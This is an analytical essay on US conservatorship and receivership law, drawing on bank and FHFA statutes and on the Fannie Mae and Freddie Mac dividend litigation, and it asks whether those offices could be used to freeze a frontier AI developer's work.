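# Conservator and receiver mandates, and their fit for freezing frontier AI work

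## What are conservators and receivers, and what would a freeze on AI work ask of them?

Conservators and receivers are the two standard kinds of custodian in United States law. A custodian is a person or body that takes legal control of a firm or its property on behalf of others. A conservator takes over a troubled firm to restore it to health and carry on its business. A receiver, at least in the statutes on banks and housing finance, takes over to liquidate the firm, which means turning its assets into money, paying claims in order of priority and bringing the firm to an end. Under those statutes, either one replaces the firm's directors and takes over its shareholders' powers.

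A government might want to halt the work of a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, without destroying what the company had built. It would need to put someone in charge of the company, and conservator and receiver are the two existing offices for that. Courts and lawmakers shaped both to deal with debts, bank deposits and mortgages, and whether either would suit this task is an open question. Most of the evidence comes from banking and housing finance, so any answer is an argument by analogy.

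### Why a firm can be worth more working than broken up

A going concern is a business that keeps operating. Even in an ordinary company, the assets can be worth much more in use than they would bring if sold off. In January 1981 the Internal Revenue Service seized the equipment, vehicles, inventory and office supplies of a firm that sold and serviced swimming pools and owed about $92,000 in taxes. The goods would have brought at most $35,000 at a liquidation sale, but they were worth an estimated $162,876 as part of the operating business.

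These figures come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Whiting Pools, Inc.* (1983). The tax debt falls between the two values, so the goods could not have covered it if sold separately but might have as part of a working business. The firm filed for reorganization the day after the seizure, and the bankruptcy court ordered the tax service to return everything, provided that the firm first paid $20,000 and then $1,000 a month. The justices agreed unanimously that bankruptcy courts can order such a return. They reasoned that Congress had presumed a debtor's assets are worth more in a revived business than "sold for scrap".

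That presumption fails for plenty of firms, and some are worth more in pieces. Liquidating a firm also doesn't have to mean breaking it up. A draft insolvency guide from the United Nations recommends a pause on creditors' claims during liquidation, partly to give whoever is in charge time to see if the business can be sold whole. American courts have long allowed such sales. Snell & Wilmer's *Receivership Law Handbook* cites an Oregon lumber and paper mill that a receiver sold in one piece in the 1930s because a piecemeal sale would have brought in little, and an Alabama telephone company whose quick sale kept its customers' phones working.

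Conservators and receivers are usually appointed when a firm is insolvent. By the two common tests, a firm is insolvent if it owes more than it owns or if it cannot pay its debts as they fall due. A company with a valuable building and no cash fails only the second test. Once a firm is insolvent, its creditors have a reason to hurry, because the first to seize a truck or a bank account gets paid and the last gets nothing. This race can break up a business that would have paid everyone more if they had all waited. Preventing it is one of the main purposes that the United Nations trade law commission gives for insolvency law. Courts and regulators do so by stopping creditors from seizing assets and putting one person in control of the firm.

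The people already running the firm can also be the danger. In a recent Texas case, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, accused a businessman of taking more than $26 million from over 100 investors to buy land and then spending nearly all of it on other things. A federal court appointed a receiver over 54 of the companies involved, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2025. The SEC's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2026) stresses that the property included a hotel and apartment complexes, which would have deteriorated unless someone actively managed them. The brief argues the government's side, but the appeals court had already accepted that no milder remedy would have both kept the assets away from the accused and kept them in good order.

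The public also has a stake in banks, because the government insures their deposits. Perhaps for that reason, regulators can take over a bank before it becomes insolvent. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Institution Insolvency* (2009) lists grounds for a takeover that include hiding the bank's books from examiners, being in an unsafe condition to do business, and willfully violating a final cease-and-desist order. Taking over a firm because of its conduct rather than its debts is therefore a familiar idea in banking. A freeze on AI work would presumably need similar grounds, since the AI company might be solvent.

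### Where the two offices came from

Receivership is much older than conservatorship. English chancery courts were appointing receivers by the reign of Elizabeth I. These courts could order people to do or stop doing things, while the ordinary courts mostly awarded money. When two parties were fighting over an estate and the judge trusted neither of them with it, he would hand it to a third person until the case was over, because otherwise the property might be gone by the time anyone won.

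In *Booth v. Clark* (1854), the U.S. Supreme Court gave what became a classic description of a receiver: an "indifferent person between parties" who is appointed provisionally and holds the property for whoever turns out to have a right to it. The receiver had very little discretion. He needed the court's permission to sue, to rent out the land, and in most cases even to spend money on repairs. Booth, a New York receiver, tried to claim money that the federal government was holding in Washington for a debtor. He lost because his authority did not extend beyond the New York court's jurisdiction. The justices thought it would have been better to make the debtor himself hand over his rights to the money while he still lived in New York.

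Bank conservators date from March 1933, when practically every bank in the country had closed. Congress passed an emergency banking law within days of President Roosevelt's inauguration. According to the magazine Financial History (2023), the law's second title provided for conservators to oversee banks too unsound to reopen. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, appointed them.

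The D.C. Circuit's *Davis Trust Co. v. Hardee* (1936) gives the clearest account of what such a conservator did. On March 14, 1933, the Comptroller put a conservator named John Poole in charge of a Washington bank. The judges explained that Congress had intended conservatorship for banks with some prospect of reopening, and that the bank's ordinary business stopped during this probationary period. Depositors could not withdraw money unless the Comptroller allowed it. Six months later, with a court's approval, Poole sold the bank's most easily saleable assets to another bank for about $4.4 million so that depositors could have half their money. In November the Comptroller declared the bank insolvent and appointed a receiver.

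Shareholders then faced a demand to help cover the losses, and they sued. They argued in part that a conservator was supposed to keep things as they were until the bank could work out its own future. The court disagreed, saying that Congress had given conservators the same powers as receivers, including the power to sell, and that conservation didn't mean only "retaining intact".

Congress has since rewritten the law, and the current *Bank Conservation Act* lets a conservator operate the bank in its own name unless the Comptroller limits that authority in the order of appointment. So the conservator's role, which began as holding closed banks, is now mainly to run open ones.

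Today the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) usually takes charge of a failed bank, sometimes as conservator but far more often as receiver. It is also the insurer, so it makes sure that depositors get their insured money, from its own fund if necessary, and then takes over their claims against the bank. That generally makes it the largest creditor of the firm it is winding up. As a rule, it must also handle the failure in whichever way costs the insurance fund least. An FDIC receiver therefore has a financial stake in the outcome, unlike the indifferent person of 1854.

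The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) is the newest of these custodians. It is best known for overseeing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, privately owned companies with federal charters that buy mortgages from lenders. Together they owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages in 2008. Until that year, their regulator could appoint a conservator for them but not a receiver, and the law gave a conservator few explicit powers. The Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008 created FHFA and allowed it to act as either conservator or receiver. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress copied FHFA's powers in these roles largely from the FDIC's. Congress left out the duty to protect an insurance fund because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac hold no deposits. On September 7, 2008, the Treasury Secretary announced that both companies were in conservatorship.

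The title "receiver" or "conservator" therefore reveals very little about the holder's powers, which depend on the statute or court order behind it. A receiver can be a court's neutral caretaker, who may do little more than keep a building in repair until a lawsuit ends, or it can be the FDIC closing a bank. A conservator can be Poole in 1933, with the bank's ordinary business stopped, or FHFA running two of the largest financial companies in the world. (In many states the word also has a meaning unrelated to firms, someone who manages the affairs of a person unable to do so.) Court-appointed receivers don't always preserve what they are given, either. The SEC notes in a bulletin for investors that the judge's order sets a receiver's authority, and that judges commonly include the power to liquidate.

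### What a freeze would consist of

Training an AI model means running very large amounts of data through it on thousands of specialized chips, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Those numbers, called weights, make up the finished model, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run it. Serving a model means running it on the developer's own or rented computers to answer customers' requests, usually for a fee.

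A freeze, then, means stopping training and other specified AI work while keeping the weights, hardware, records and key staff intact, so that the stop can be reversed. For the custodian it comes down to a list of tasks:

- Stop the training runs. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals during a run, so an orderly halt should cost little, and the run can later resume from the last saved copy. The harder part is deciding what else to stop. Small experiments matter, and so does further training of a finished model, which can add abilities without any large new run.
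- Decide whether existing services continue. Customers may have built their own products on a model, and their fees may be most of the company's income. But a custodian who keeps serving them is operating a business, with prices, outages and complaints.
- Secure the weights against copying and against deletion. These two aims pull in different directions, because every spare copy that guards against loss also gives a thief one more target. A thief who copies the file leaves the original where it was, so the custodian may never notice. Copies on servers abroad bring back Booth's difficulty: an American custodian can give orders to the company's employees at home, but may have no direct power over the machine.
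- Keep the hardware and the records. Chips need power, cooling and repair, and a developer that rents them from a cloud company has to go on paying or lose them. The records include code, training data, logs of experiments and the results of safety tests. Without them even the company's own engineers would struggle to pick the work up again, and outsiders would find it harder to work out what the models can do.
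- Keep enough staff to restart the work or to dismantle it safely. This is probably the least controllable item, since employees can resign, and researchers whose research has stopped have an obvious reason to.

Only the first task involves stopping something. The others require ongoing work, such as paying salaries, renewing leases, guarding computers, and perhaps answering customers. A frozen AI developer would therefore need a manager, as the hotel in Texas did.

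The company would also lose value during the freeze. Its weights would not degrade, but staff would leave, competitors would catch up and chips would become outdated. Even if a custodian carried out every task on the list well, the company's value could still fall from something like the pool firm's higher figure toward its lower one. That would count as failure in a bank case, but here the loss may simply be a consequence of the freeze, and somebody would have to decide beforehand who bears it.

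Neither mandate fits a freeze well. Congress empowers a conservator to carry on the firm's business, and a large part of a frontier developer's business is training the next model. A bank receiver winds the firm up and sells its assets, and a frontier developer's most valuable asset may be its model weights, which a buyer could start using immediately. A freeze requires the company to survive without operating as before. Poole's first months at the closed bank in Washington look closer to that than anything in modern FDIC or FHFA practice, though even he had and used the power to sell.

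## What does the law tell each of them to do?

Congress set out the jobs of conservator and receiver in two long statutes. Section 1821 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, *Insurance Funds*, covers banks and gives the FDIC its powers. Section 4617 of the same title, *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*, covers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and Congress rewrote it in 2008 for FHFA. It also covers the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to banks and other mortgage lenders.

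Congress modeled FHFA's powers on the FDIC's, so the two lists of general powers follow nearly the same order and often use the same words. Any difference in wording is therefore probably deliberate.

### Powers that both offices have

Once appointed, a custodian automatically takes over all the firm's rights and powers, and any that its shareholders, directors and officers had over it. No vote or signature is needed. The custodian can then run the whole business, collect money owed to the firm, and act in the firm's name.

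Under both statutes, a conservator or receiver can hand any of these functions back to the directors, officers or shareholders. FHFA brought in new chief executives and boards at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac after taking them over. According to FHFA, the boards and managers must consult it and get its approval where it directs, and it keeps ultimate authority over all operations. A custodian of an AI developer would presumably need to delegate in a similar way, since few public officials could run a training cluster.

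Conservators and receivers also have the power to "preserve and conserve" the firm's assets and property. That phrase is the closest in either statute to describing a freeze. But they do not have to use this power, and the same list of powers allows them to sell those assets.

A custodian can transfer the firm's assets and debts to someone else without anyone's consent. A company that has promised a lender not to sell its headquarters normally has to keep the promise or renegotiate it, but FHFA does not. Under section 1237.3 of its regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conservatorship And Receivership*, a transfer by FHFA overrides any such restriction unless FHFA agreed to the restriction while acting in the same role. Bank of America asked for notice and a hearing before any sale outside the ordinary course of business. FHFA refused, explaining in the preamble to the final rule,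 FHFA's *Conservatorship and Receivership* (2011), that this would keep a custodian from acting quickly.

The housing statute allows these transfers when a firm is "in default". FHFA's regulation defines default as any official decision by the agency's Director that leads to the appointment of a conservator or receiver, so even a firm that has paid every bill is in default as soon as FHFA takes it over.

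The FDIC's transfer powers differ slightly from FHFA's. The FDIC needs a banking regulator's approval to move a failed bank's assets to another existing bank, but it can merge the failed bank into a healthy one. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress gave FHFA no express power to do that.

Under both statutes, a custodian that sells assets must get the highest present value it can, keep losses down and treat bidders fairly. This rule is sensible for mortgages and office buildings, but if Congress copied it into a law on AI, a custodian selling model weights would have to seek the best price, and the buyer's plans for them would not count under the rule. Congress could add a condition on the buyer's plans. In the bank statute, it added a public aim to the same list, telling the FDIC to preserve affordable housing for people on low and moderate incomes when it sells a failed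 bank's assets.

Neither agency takes orders from any other federal or state agency while it acts as custodian, although a bank in conservatorship remains under its usual regulator's supervision. Courts can rarely restrain either agency. Each can take any action that its statute authorizes and that it considers in the best interests of the firm or of the agency itself, a phrase that courts have since had to interpret. The FDIC may also consider depositors' interests.

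### Canceling contracts and enforcing them

A company that stops part of its work usually still has contracts for that part. A conservator or receiver can repudiate, or cancel, any contract or lease if it decides, at its discretion, that the contract is burdensome and that canceling it would help with the orderly running of the firm's affairs.

Congress required only that the custodian decide within a "reasonable period". FHFA set the period at 18 months for the firms it oversees. The Federal Home Loan Banks had wanted six months, but FHFA replied that, in its experience with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, it could take at least 18 months to collect the facts needed to decide.

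The other party to a canceled contract can claim damages for its direct losses, usually measured as of the day the custodian took over, but not for lost profits. Landlords can claim even less. They can collect rent up to the cancellation and any rent already overdue, but nothing for the years left on the lease. A frontier AI developer may rent most of its chips from a cloud company. It isn't obvious whether a court would treat that agreement as a lease or as a contract for services, and the difference could greatly affect how much the cloud company can claim.

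Suppliers who keep working after the takeover are better protected. If the custodian accepts their services before deciding whether to cancel, it must pay the contract price and treat the payment as an administrative expense. In a receivership, that puts the supplier ahead of every other unsecured creditor. The custodian can still cancel later.

Under both statutes, a custodian can also enforce most of the firm's contracts, even if they let the other side withdraw when the firm becomes insolvent or someone takes it over. Such clauses are common in commercial contracts. For the first 45 days of a conservatorship, or the first 90 days of a receivership, nobody may cancel a contract with the firm, call in a loan early or seize the firm's property without the custodian's consent. During that time, the custodian must keep meeting the firm's obligations under its contracts, such as paying rent.

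This protection does not cover liability insurance for directors and officers. Swaps, repurchase agreements and similar financial contracts have separate rules, under which the other side cannot close out a contract solely because a conservator has been appointed. If a receiver is appointed, the other side may be able to close out the contract after waiting only until 5 p.m. on the next business day, unless the receiver has already transferred it to someone else.

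In a freeze, a custodian could use these powers to keep the lease on a data center and cancel an order for next year's chips. Conservators and receivers both have them, so they are no reason to prefer one over the other. Oddly, the conservator, whose firm is supposed to survive, gets shorter protection from creditors. Congress may have assumed that a firm still in business would be paying its bills.

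### "May" and "shall"

The main difference between the offices is in two short clauses. The conservator clause is nearly identical in both statutes. A conservator may take action necessary to put the firm "in a sound and solvent condition", and action appropriate to carry on its business and preserve and conserve its assets.

The law says the conservator "may" act, so a conservator who concludes that the firm is beyond saving can give up without breaking the law. But the permission is for particular purposes, and halting the main business of a healthy company isn't obviously one of them. A government lawyer could argue that preserving the assets is a sufficient purpose by itself, but the clause uses "and" to join preserving the assets to carrying on the business.

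The opening of the housing statute offers little support for a freeze. It says the Director may choose to appoint FHFA as conservator or receiver to reorganize a firm, rehabilitate it or wind up its affairs, but it doesn't list freezing the firm as a purpose.

FHFA as receiver "shall place the regulated entity in liquidation" and turn its assets into money. But the FDIC as receiver of a bank can choose whether to liquidate. It "may" do so, with "due regard to the conditions of credit in the locality". The Congressional Research Service quotes a banking law manual that takes this to mean that the FDIC should consider delaying sales when the local economy is depressed.

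In a statute, "shall" usually creates a duty and "may" leaves a choice. As receiver, FHFA must liquidate, though it can choose how, and the clause sets no deadline for finishing. Going by its clause alone, the FDIC as receiver could instead merge a bank into another one or, in theory, hold the assets.

In practice the FDIC has less discretion than this suggests. Under a separate passage in the bank statute, when a regulator appoints a receiver to liquidate or wind up a federally chartered bank, the receiver "shall" be the FDIC. This only determines who the receiver is and doesn't order liquidation, but it shows that Congress saw liquidating or winding up the bank as the receiver's job. The FDIC would also struggle to reconcile holding a closed bank's assets for years with its duty to keep the insurance fund's costs as low as possible.

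It isn't clear from the text why Congress changed the verb in 2008. One possible reason is that Congress also required FHFA, as receiver of Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, to set up a bridge entity that would take over the company's charter. Congress could then order the old company liquidated without shutting down a large part of the mortgage market.

When FHFA wrote its regulation, it had to decide how much business a receiver can carry on if it has to liquidate. The draft of section 1237.3, published in 2010, gave FHFA as receiver the power to continue a firm's mission and to support the national housing finance markets. The Federal Home Loan Banks objected that only a conservator could do these things, because a receiver has to liquidate. FHFA agreed that some of these activities fit a receivership less well, and it added a sentence on the receiver's duty to liquidate.

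But FHFA kept some of the power. It wrote that a receiver has to balance continuing some operations against ending others, and that this could include temporarily supporting the failed firm's mission. The final regulation still allows FHFA to continue the mission as conservator or receiver, where it thinks this appropriate. Under the same reading, a receiver for an AI developer could keep the computers cooled and the guards on duty for some time, as long as it was working toward selling the assets and closing the company.

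### Shareholders, creditors and the charter

The table compares the two offices on the main points. The entries for conservators hold under both statutes.

| | Conservator | FDIC as receiver | FHFA as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instruction | May restore the firm and carry on its business | May liquidate | Shall liquidate |
| Longest pause in lawsuits | 45 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Bar on others canceling contracts | 45 days | 90 days | 90 days |
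| Formal process for creditors' claims | No | Yes | Yes |
| Order of payment for unsecured claims | None laid down | Receiver's costs, deposits, general creditors, subordinated creditors, shareholders | The same, without deposits |

Shareholders of a firm in conservatorship still own their shares, but the conservator has taken over their powers, including their votes. FHFA's regulation bars the firm from paying money out to shareholders, including dividends, unless the Director approves, for instance because the payment would strengthen the firm in the long run or serve the public interest. If the conservatorship ends well, the shareholders can hope to get a working company back.

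Under the housing statute, appointing a receiver ends that hope, because it terminates every right that shareholders and creditors have against the company's assets except the right to payment through the claims process. Shareholders come last in that process, so they are paid only if money remains after all the creditors have been paid. The bank statute's list of general powers has no matching clause, although shareholders also come last under that statute.

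FHFA's regulation put claims from investors who say a company defrauded them in the same last place, which drew some of the fiercest objections to the draft. Lawyers for shareholders argued that this would leave victims of fraud with no real remedy. FHFA answered that Treasury money was keeping Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac solvent, so paying these claims would move money from taxpayers to shareholders. Shareholders in a frozen AI developer might well claim that the company had misled them about its risks, and an AI law would have to decide how to rank those claims.

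A conservator runs no claims process. The firm is still in business, and its creditors deal with it more or less as before. A receiver has to find out who the creditors are and what the firm owes them, in these steps:

1. It publishes a notice that gives creditors at least 90 days to send in their claims, and repeats the notice after about one month and again after about two. It also writes to every creditor in the firm's books.
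2. It decides on each claim within 180 days of receiving it.
3. A creditor who disagrees has 60 days to go to court. After that the rejection is final.
4. The receiver pays the claims it has accepted, in order of priority, as far as the money goes.

Creditors who hold collateral and would suffer irreparable harm by waiting can use a faster, 90-day track. Late claims generally fail. The FDIC can make an exception for someone who didn't hear of the receivership in time, but the housing statute has no such exception.

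A receiver owes each creditor at most what they would have received in a plain liquidation, so creditors can't demand a share of the value that the receiver saves by keeping the business together in a bridge entity. If this rule had applied to the swimming pool firm of 1981 and a liquidator would have sold its goods for $35,000, the creditors could have demanded only their share of that $35,000, even though the goods were worth over four times as much in use.

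Lawsuits against the firm don't stop automatically. The custodian has to ask for a pause, and the court must grant it, for up to 45 days to a conservator and 90 to a receiver. The law also bars courts from ordering the seizure of assets in a receiver's possession, but that provision doesn't mention conservators. Shareholders' lawyers pointed this out when FHFA proposed to stop paying claims from most investor lawsuits during a conservatorship, and argued that someone who had won a judgment could seize the company's assets.

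FHFA replied that declining to pay a money judgment doesn't defy a court, because the judgment settles what a party owes without ordering it to pay. It also cited a 1991 appeals court decision that reversed an order requiring a bank in conservatorship to pay into its pension plan. This answers the charge of defiance, but it doesn't show that a creditor who wins a judgment would be barred from pursuing the assets.

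Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac each exist and do business under a special federal law, called a charter. Under the housing statute, the charter doesn't count as an asset of the company, creditors have no claim on it, and a receiver may not revoke it. It passes to the bridge entity. In effect, FHFA can close either company but can't withdraw the permission to do its work. An AI developer is an ordinary corporation with no such charter. If Congress wanted to liquidate an AI company and also keep its work from continuing under another name, it would have to address the second aim separately.

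### How a conservatorship becomes a receivership

FHFA can't always choose whether to act as conservator or receiver. Under the housing statute, its Director must appoint it as receiver after finding in writing that, for the past 60 days, either the company's assets have been worth less than its obligations or the company has generally not been paying its debts as they fall due, leaving aside debts in genuine dispute. The appointment immediately ends any conservatorship.

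The Director has to check this only when a company is critically undercapitalized, which means that its capital has fallen into the lowest category. The Director must then make a written determination within 30 days, and another at least every 30 days after that. FHFA's regulation allows the agency to suspend a company's capital category during a conservatorship, which might remove the duty to check but would not change what the Director has to do after making the finding.

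The company can sue within 30 days of an appointment to have FHFA removed. Apart from that suit, the statute has no procedure for turning a receivership back into a conservatorship. Shareholders in a receivership have also lost every right except the right to be paid last, so there would be little left to restore.

The rule has already shaped how FHFA acts. By 2011, as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, FHFA had drawn on the Treasury's support several times. It explained that it did so to keep the companies from having a negative net worth, which would have triggered mandatory receivership. The conservatorships continued because the Treasury was prepared to cover the losses.

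The law is less strict for the FDIC. Bank regulators face a deadline too, but they can get around it in ways that FHFA's Director can't. The Congressional Research Service describes the appointment of a receiver for a bank as always discretionary, but a footnote in the same report qualifies this. When a bank becomes critically undercapitalized, its regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver or, if the FDIC agrees, a conservator. The regulator can do something else if it documents its reasons and the FDIC concurs, but it must renew that decision when the 90 days are up.

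The 60-day rule would be a serious problem for a freeze. A frozen AI developer would still have bills to pay, and perhaps much less income, so the freeze could make it insolvent. If Congress had given it a conservator under a copy of the housing statute, the law would then require a receiver to sell the assets that the freeze was meant to keep in place. To avoid this, Congress would have to drop the rule or find someone to pay the bills.

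### One company's first day under each office

Calder is an invented AI developer with 600 employees. It has one finished model, which customers pay to use, and a larger one halfway through training. It rents its chips for $30 million a month. It owes a bank $200 million, and the bank can demand early repayment if anyone takes control of the company. Calder can pay its debts. Suppose Congress has copied FHFA's powers unchanged into a law on AI developers, and the government takes over Calder.

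If the government appoints a conservator, that person immediately takes over the powers of the board, the chief executive and the shareholders. The chief executive stays only if the conservator wants it. The bank can't call in its $200 million loan for 45 days without the conservator's consent. The chip supplier can't cancel its contract during those days either, though the conservator has to keep paying for the chips. Shareholders still own their shares but can't vote them, and customers probably notice nothing.

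Then the engineers ask about the training run. The conservator can stop it, just as the board could have on Sunday, but would have trouble explaining how stopping it serves the purposes in the statute. Calder doesn't need to be restored to solvency, and stopping the run hardly counts as carrying on its business. The best remaining argument is that stopping preserves the company's assets, but the engineers could reply that finishing the model would make them more valuable.

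If the government appoints a receiver instead, much of Monday is the same. The receiver takes over the same powers, and the bank and the chip supplier have to wait 90 days instead of 45. But the shareholders now have a claim only to whatever is left after Calder has paid everyone else, and the receiver's staff are drafting the first notice to creditors.

The receiver can stop the training run more easily, since it has no duty to build up a company it is about to close. It would still have to ask whether a finished model would raise the sale price by more than the cost of the remaining training. Calder's existing model is also for sale. The receiver can keep it under guard while looking for buyers, and can take some time over the search, but it has no authority to lock the weights away indefinitely, because the statute requires it to liquidate.

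## How far may a conservator depart from restoring the firm?

American courts have probably come closest to the Calder conservator's problem in a long dispute over dividends. In August 2012 FHFA, as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, agreed that the two companies would hand the Treasury almost everything they earned. Shareholders sued, arguing that a conservator's job is to restore a company and that FHFA had made restoration impossible. Appeals courts disagreed about whether that mattered. The Supreme Court settled the question in FHFA's favor in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), on a ground that some other conservators may not be able to use.

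### How the dividend changed

FHFA took over the companies during a collapse in house prices. *Brief for the Federal Parties* (Wall, Mooppan and colleagues), the government's main filing in the Supreme Court, puts the companies' losses for 2008 at $108 billion, more than the $95 billion they had earned in the previous 37 years combined. Private investors would not put in new money, so the day after the takeover the Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion. A company could draw on this in any quarter when its debts exceeded its assets.

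In return, the Treasury received a new class of shares with a liquidation preference, the sum it would collect ahead of all other shareholders if the company closed. The preference began at $1 billion for each company and rose by a dollar for every dollar the company drew. Each company also had to pay the Treasury a quarterly cash dividend at a yearly rate of 10% of the preference.

Suppose a company's preference has reached $100 billion and it owes a $10 billion dividend for the year, but it earns only $6 billion and has no other money to spare. It draws the missing $4 billion from the Treasury and pays it straight back, which raises the preference to $104 billion and the next year's dividend to $10.4 billion. The companies did something like this. By the middle of 2012 they had drawn over $187 billion and used $26 billion of it to pay dividends. The Treasury had raised its commitment twice,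 but a cap was due to return at the end of the year, after which every such draw would use up part of a limited sum.

The agreement of August 2012, usually called the net worth sweep, ended these draws. Each quarter, each company would pay the amount by which its net worth (assets minus debts) exceeded a reserve, which started at $3 billion and was to fall to zero by 2018. Under the initial reserve, a company with a net worth of $10 billion would pay $7 billion, and one with $2 billion would pay nothing. The companies would no longer have to borrow to pay dividends, but they could not save anything from a good quarter. The payments also did not reduce the liquidation preference, so the Treasury's claim would stay the same no matter how much the companies paid.

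Within two years, both companies had paid the Treasury more than they had ever received from it. Krimminger and Calabria (2015), in *The Conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, took the totals up to September 30, 2014 from testimony by FHFA's Director:

| | Received from the Treasury | Paid to the Treasury | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae | $116.1 billion | $130.5 billion | $14.4 billion |
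| Freddie Mac | $71.3 billion | $88.2 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Both | $187.4 billion | $218.7 billion | $31.3 billion |

The Treasury's liquidation preference still stood at about $189 billion, so a 10% dividend would have cost the companies about $19 billion a year. Under the sweep, they paid about $200 billion from 2013 to 2016, including $130 billion in 2013 alone. According to the Supreme Court, that total was at least $124 billion more than they would have owed under the old formula. In 2015, however, they paid $15.8 billion, about $3 billion less than the fixed dividend.

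Shareholders believed that officials had expected the money. The D.C. Circuit's *Perry Capital LLC v. Mnuchin* (2017) describes their evidence, which included signs that both companies were about to record large one-time gains from tax assets. Fannie Mae had also told officials that summer that the two companies would need less than $9 billion more from the Treasury to cover their dividends through 2022. The government pointed to the companies' public filings, in which both predicted that they could not afford the 10% dividend in the long run. The judges didn't decide who was right. All of them, including the dissenter, considered motive irrelevant, so the remaining question was what a conservator is allowed to do.

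### The case for a duty to restore

On the narrow reading, a conservator must try to restore the firm, and must give way to a receiver if that proves impossible. Michael Krimminger and Mark Calabria make the fullest case for this reading. Both worked on the policy behind the 2008 housing statute, Krimminger as an adviser at the FDIC and Calabria on the staff of the Senate Banking Committee. Neither was a neutral observer. Krimminger later worked on a brief supporting the shareholders in the D.C. Circuit, and Calabria was FHFA's Director in January 2021, when the agency and the Treasury suspended the dividends so the companies could build capital.

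Krimminger and Calabria start from the Senate staff's reason for copying the bank statute, which was to carry over the FDIC's precedent. In banking, they argue, a "sound and solvent" firm is one that meets the regulator's capital requirements and its other standards for normal business. A conservator has to work toward that condition within a limited time. A company that hands over its whole surplus every quarter can never reach it, so on this view FHFA stopped doing a conservator's job in August 2012.

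Krimminger and Calabria support this with the FDIC's record of rescuing weak banks in the 1980s and early 1990s. The FDIC required a rescued bank to end up with enough capital and a reasonable prospect of surviving. It took back its money with interest, usually at less than one percentage point above the Treasury bill rate, and left later profits to the shareholders. Its best-known rescue was of Continental Illinois, then the country's seventh-largest bank, in 1984. The shareholders eventually got nothing. Krimminger and Calabria attribute this to losses on assets that the FDIC had taken over, under terms agreed at the start, and say the bank itself returned to private investors in good health.

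The comparison is useful but imperfect, because most of those rescues were loans and investments in banks that never had a conservator. The two authors report that in the late 1980s the government typically used conservatorships of failed savings institutions to keep them operating and shrink them until a receiver could take over. They explain that most of these institutions had already passed through one receivership, where the law protected the old shareholders and creditors. That may answer the complaint about fairness, but conservators had still been shrinking firms for years without trying to restore them.

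Krimminger and Calabria also think the government contradicted itself about solvency. If Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could pay their debts only with the Treasury's help, they were insolvent, and the housing statute required a receiver. If they were solvent, FHFA had no reason to give away their earnings. The government replied that the companies were solvent as long as the Treasury stood behind them. Krimminger and Calabria call this farcical, because then no company with a government guarantee could ever be insolvent. But the housing statute's test doesn't depend on where a company gets the money to pay its bills.

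Judge Janice Rogers Brown, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, based the narrow reading mainly on the statute's wording. She wrote that FHFA may choose to be conservator or receiver but must then keep to that role, and that there is no "hybrid conservator-receiver". On her reading, the conservator clause uses the word "may" because rescues sometimes fail and Congress didn't want to make failure illegal. She did not think this allowed a conservator to set out to prevent a recovery.

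Brown also relied on the history of the word. Under judge-made common law, a conservator was a guardian and could not act for his own benefit or a third party's. She assumed that Congress kept this meaning when it borrowed the word. The Eighth Circuit had said something similar about banks in *RTC v. CedarMinn* (1992), a dispute over canceled leases. It said the idea that a conservator keeps an institution running dated back to the 1930s, and it held that conservators and receivers have different duties. Other appeals courts agreed during the 1990s. These decisions are good evidence of how judges understood a conservator's purpose, but weaker evidence that a court would enforce that purpose. The D.C. Circuit's own 1936 decision on the closed Washington bank had given conservators considerable freedom to sell.

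The government's statements supported Brown's case. In 2011, in explaining its regulation, FHFA wrote that draining capital from a company in conservatorship would be inconsistent with its statutory goals. It agreed to the sweep 14 months later. The Treasury announced the sweep as a step toward "winding down" the companies, and FHFA's acting head told Congress that they would not be building capital to regain their old status. Winding up a company is a receiver's job under the statute, so Brown called the sweep a "de facto liquidation", carried out without the protections that creditors and shareholders get in a real one.

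In 2019 the full Fifth Circuit, badly divided, sided with the shareholders on this point and revived their claim that FHFA had exceeded its powers. Wall and colleagues objected that the majority had imposed limits with no basis in the statute's text, drawing them instead from the rules on receivership, the common law, and the shareholders' allegations about the sweep's purpose and effects.

### The case for discretion

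The two judges in the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the same clause imposes no duty. "May means may", they wrote, quoting an earlier case. Congress used "shall" elsewhere in the section to impose duties, but it never required FHFA to build up capital for shareholders. If it had meant to limit a conservator to restoring the firm, it could have written "may only". Congress also listed reorganizing a company among the purposes of a takeover, so a conservator doesn't have to restore the company to its previous form.

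The majority also noted that the shareholders accepted the original 2008 deal as lawful, and that this deal already stopped the companies from paying anyone else a dividend without the Treasury's consent. In its view, the sweep changed only how much the Treasury received. The majority added that a conservatorship can lead to a receivership, so a conservator must be able to prepare for one. A conservator may even act with liquidation in mind, provided that each step is one a conservator is allowed to take.

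They also thought the facts ruled out a liquidation, because companies that were closing down would not have taken on so much new business. In the four years after the sweep began, the companies bought at least 11 million mortgages, and Fannie Mae issued more than $1.5 trillion of securities backed by home loans.

Chief Judge Diane Wood (2018), writing for the Seventh Circuit in *Roberts v. Federal Housing Finance Agency*, went further. She pointed out that the power to "preserve and conserve" assets appears twice in the housing statute, once in a list of powers shared by conservators and receivers and once in the conservator clause. In the shared list it has to be optional, because a receiver's job is to sell the assets. She concluded that it must be optional for a conservator too, or the two passages would conflict. This argument is less convincing than the one from the plain word "may",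 because Congress could allow both offices to do something and also require one of them to do it.

Wood then reasoned that the conservator clause gives FHFA extra authority, and that the clause's stated purposes limit the agency only when nothing else in the statute authorizes its action. FHFA usually has other authority, because it can operate a company with all the powers of its directors, officers and shareholders. In her view, a court should therefore ask only whether the conservator did something "fundamentally inconsistent" with its powers. If other courts followed this approach, the stated purposes of a conservatorship would almost never restrain a conservator.

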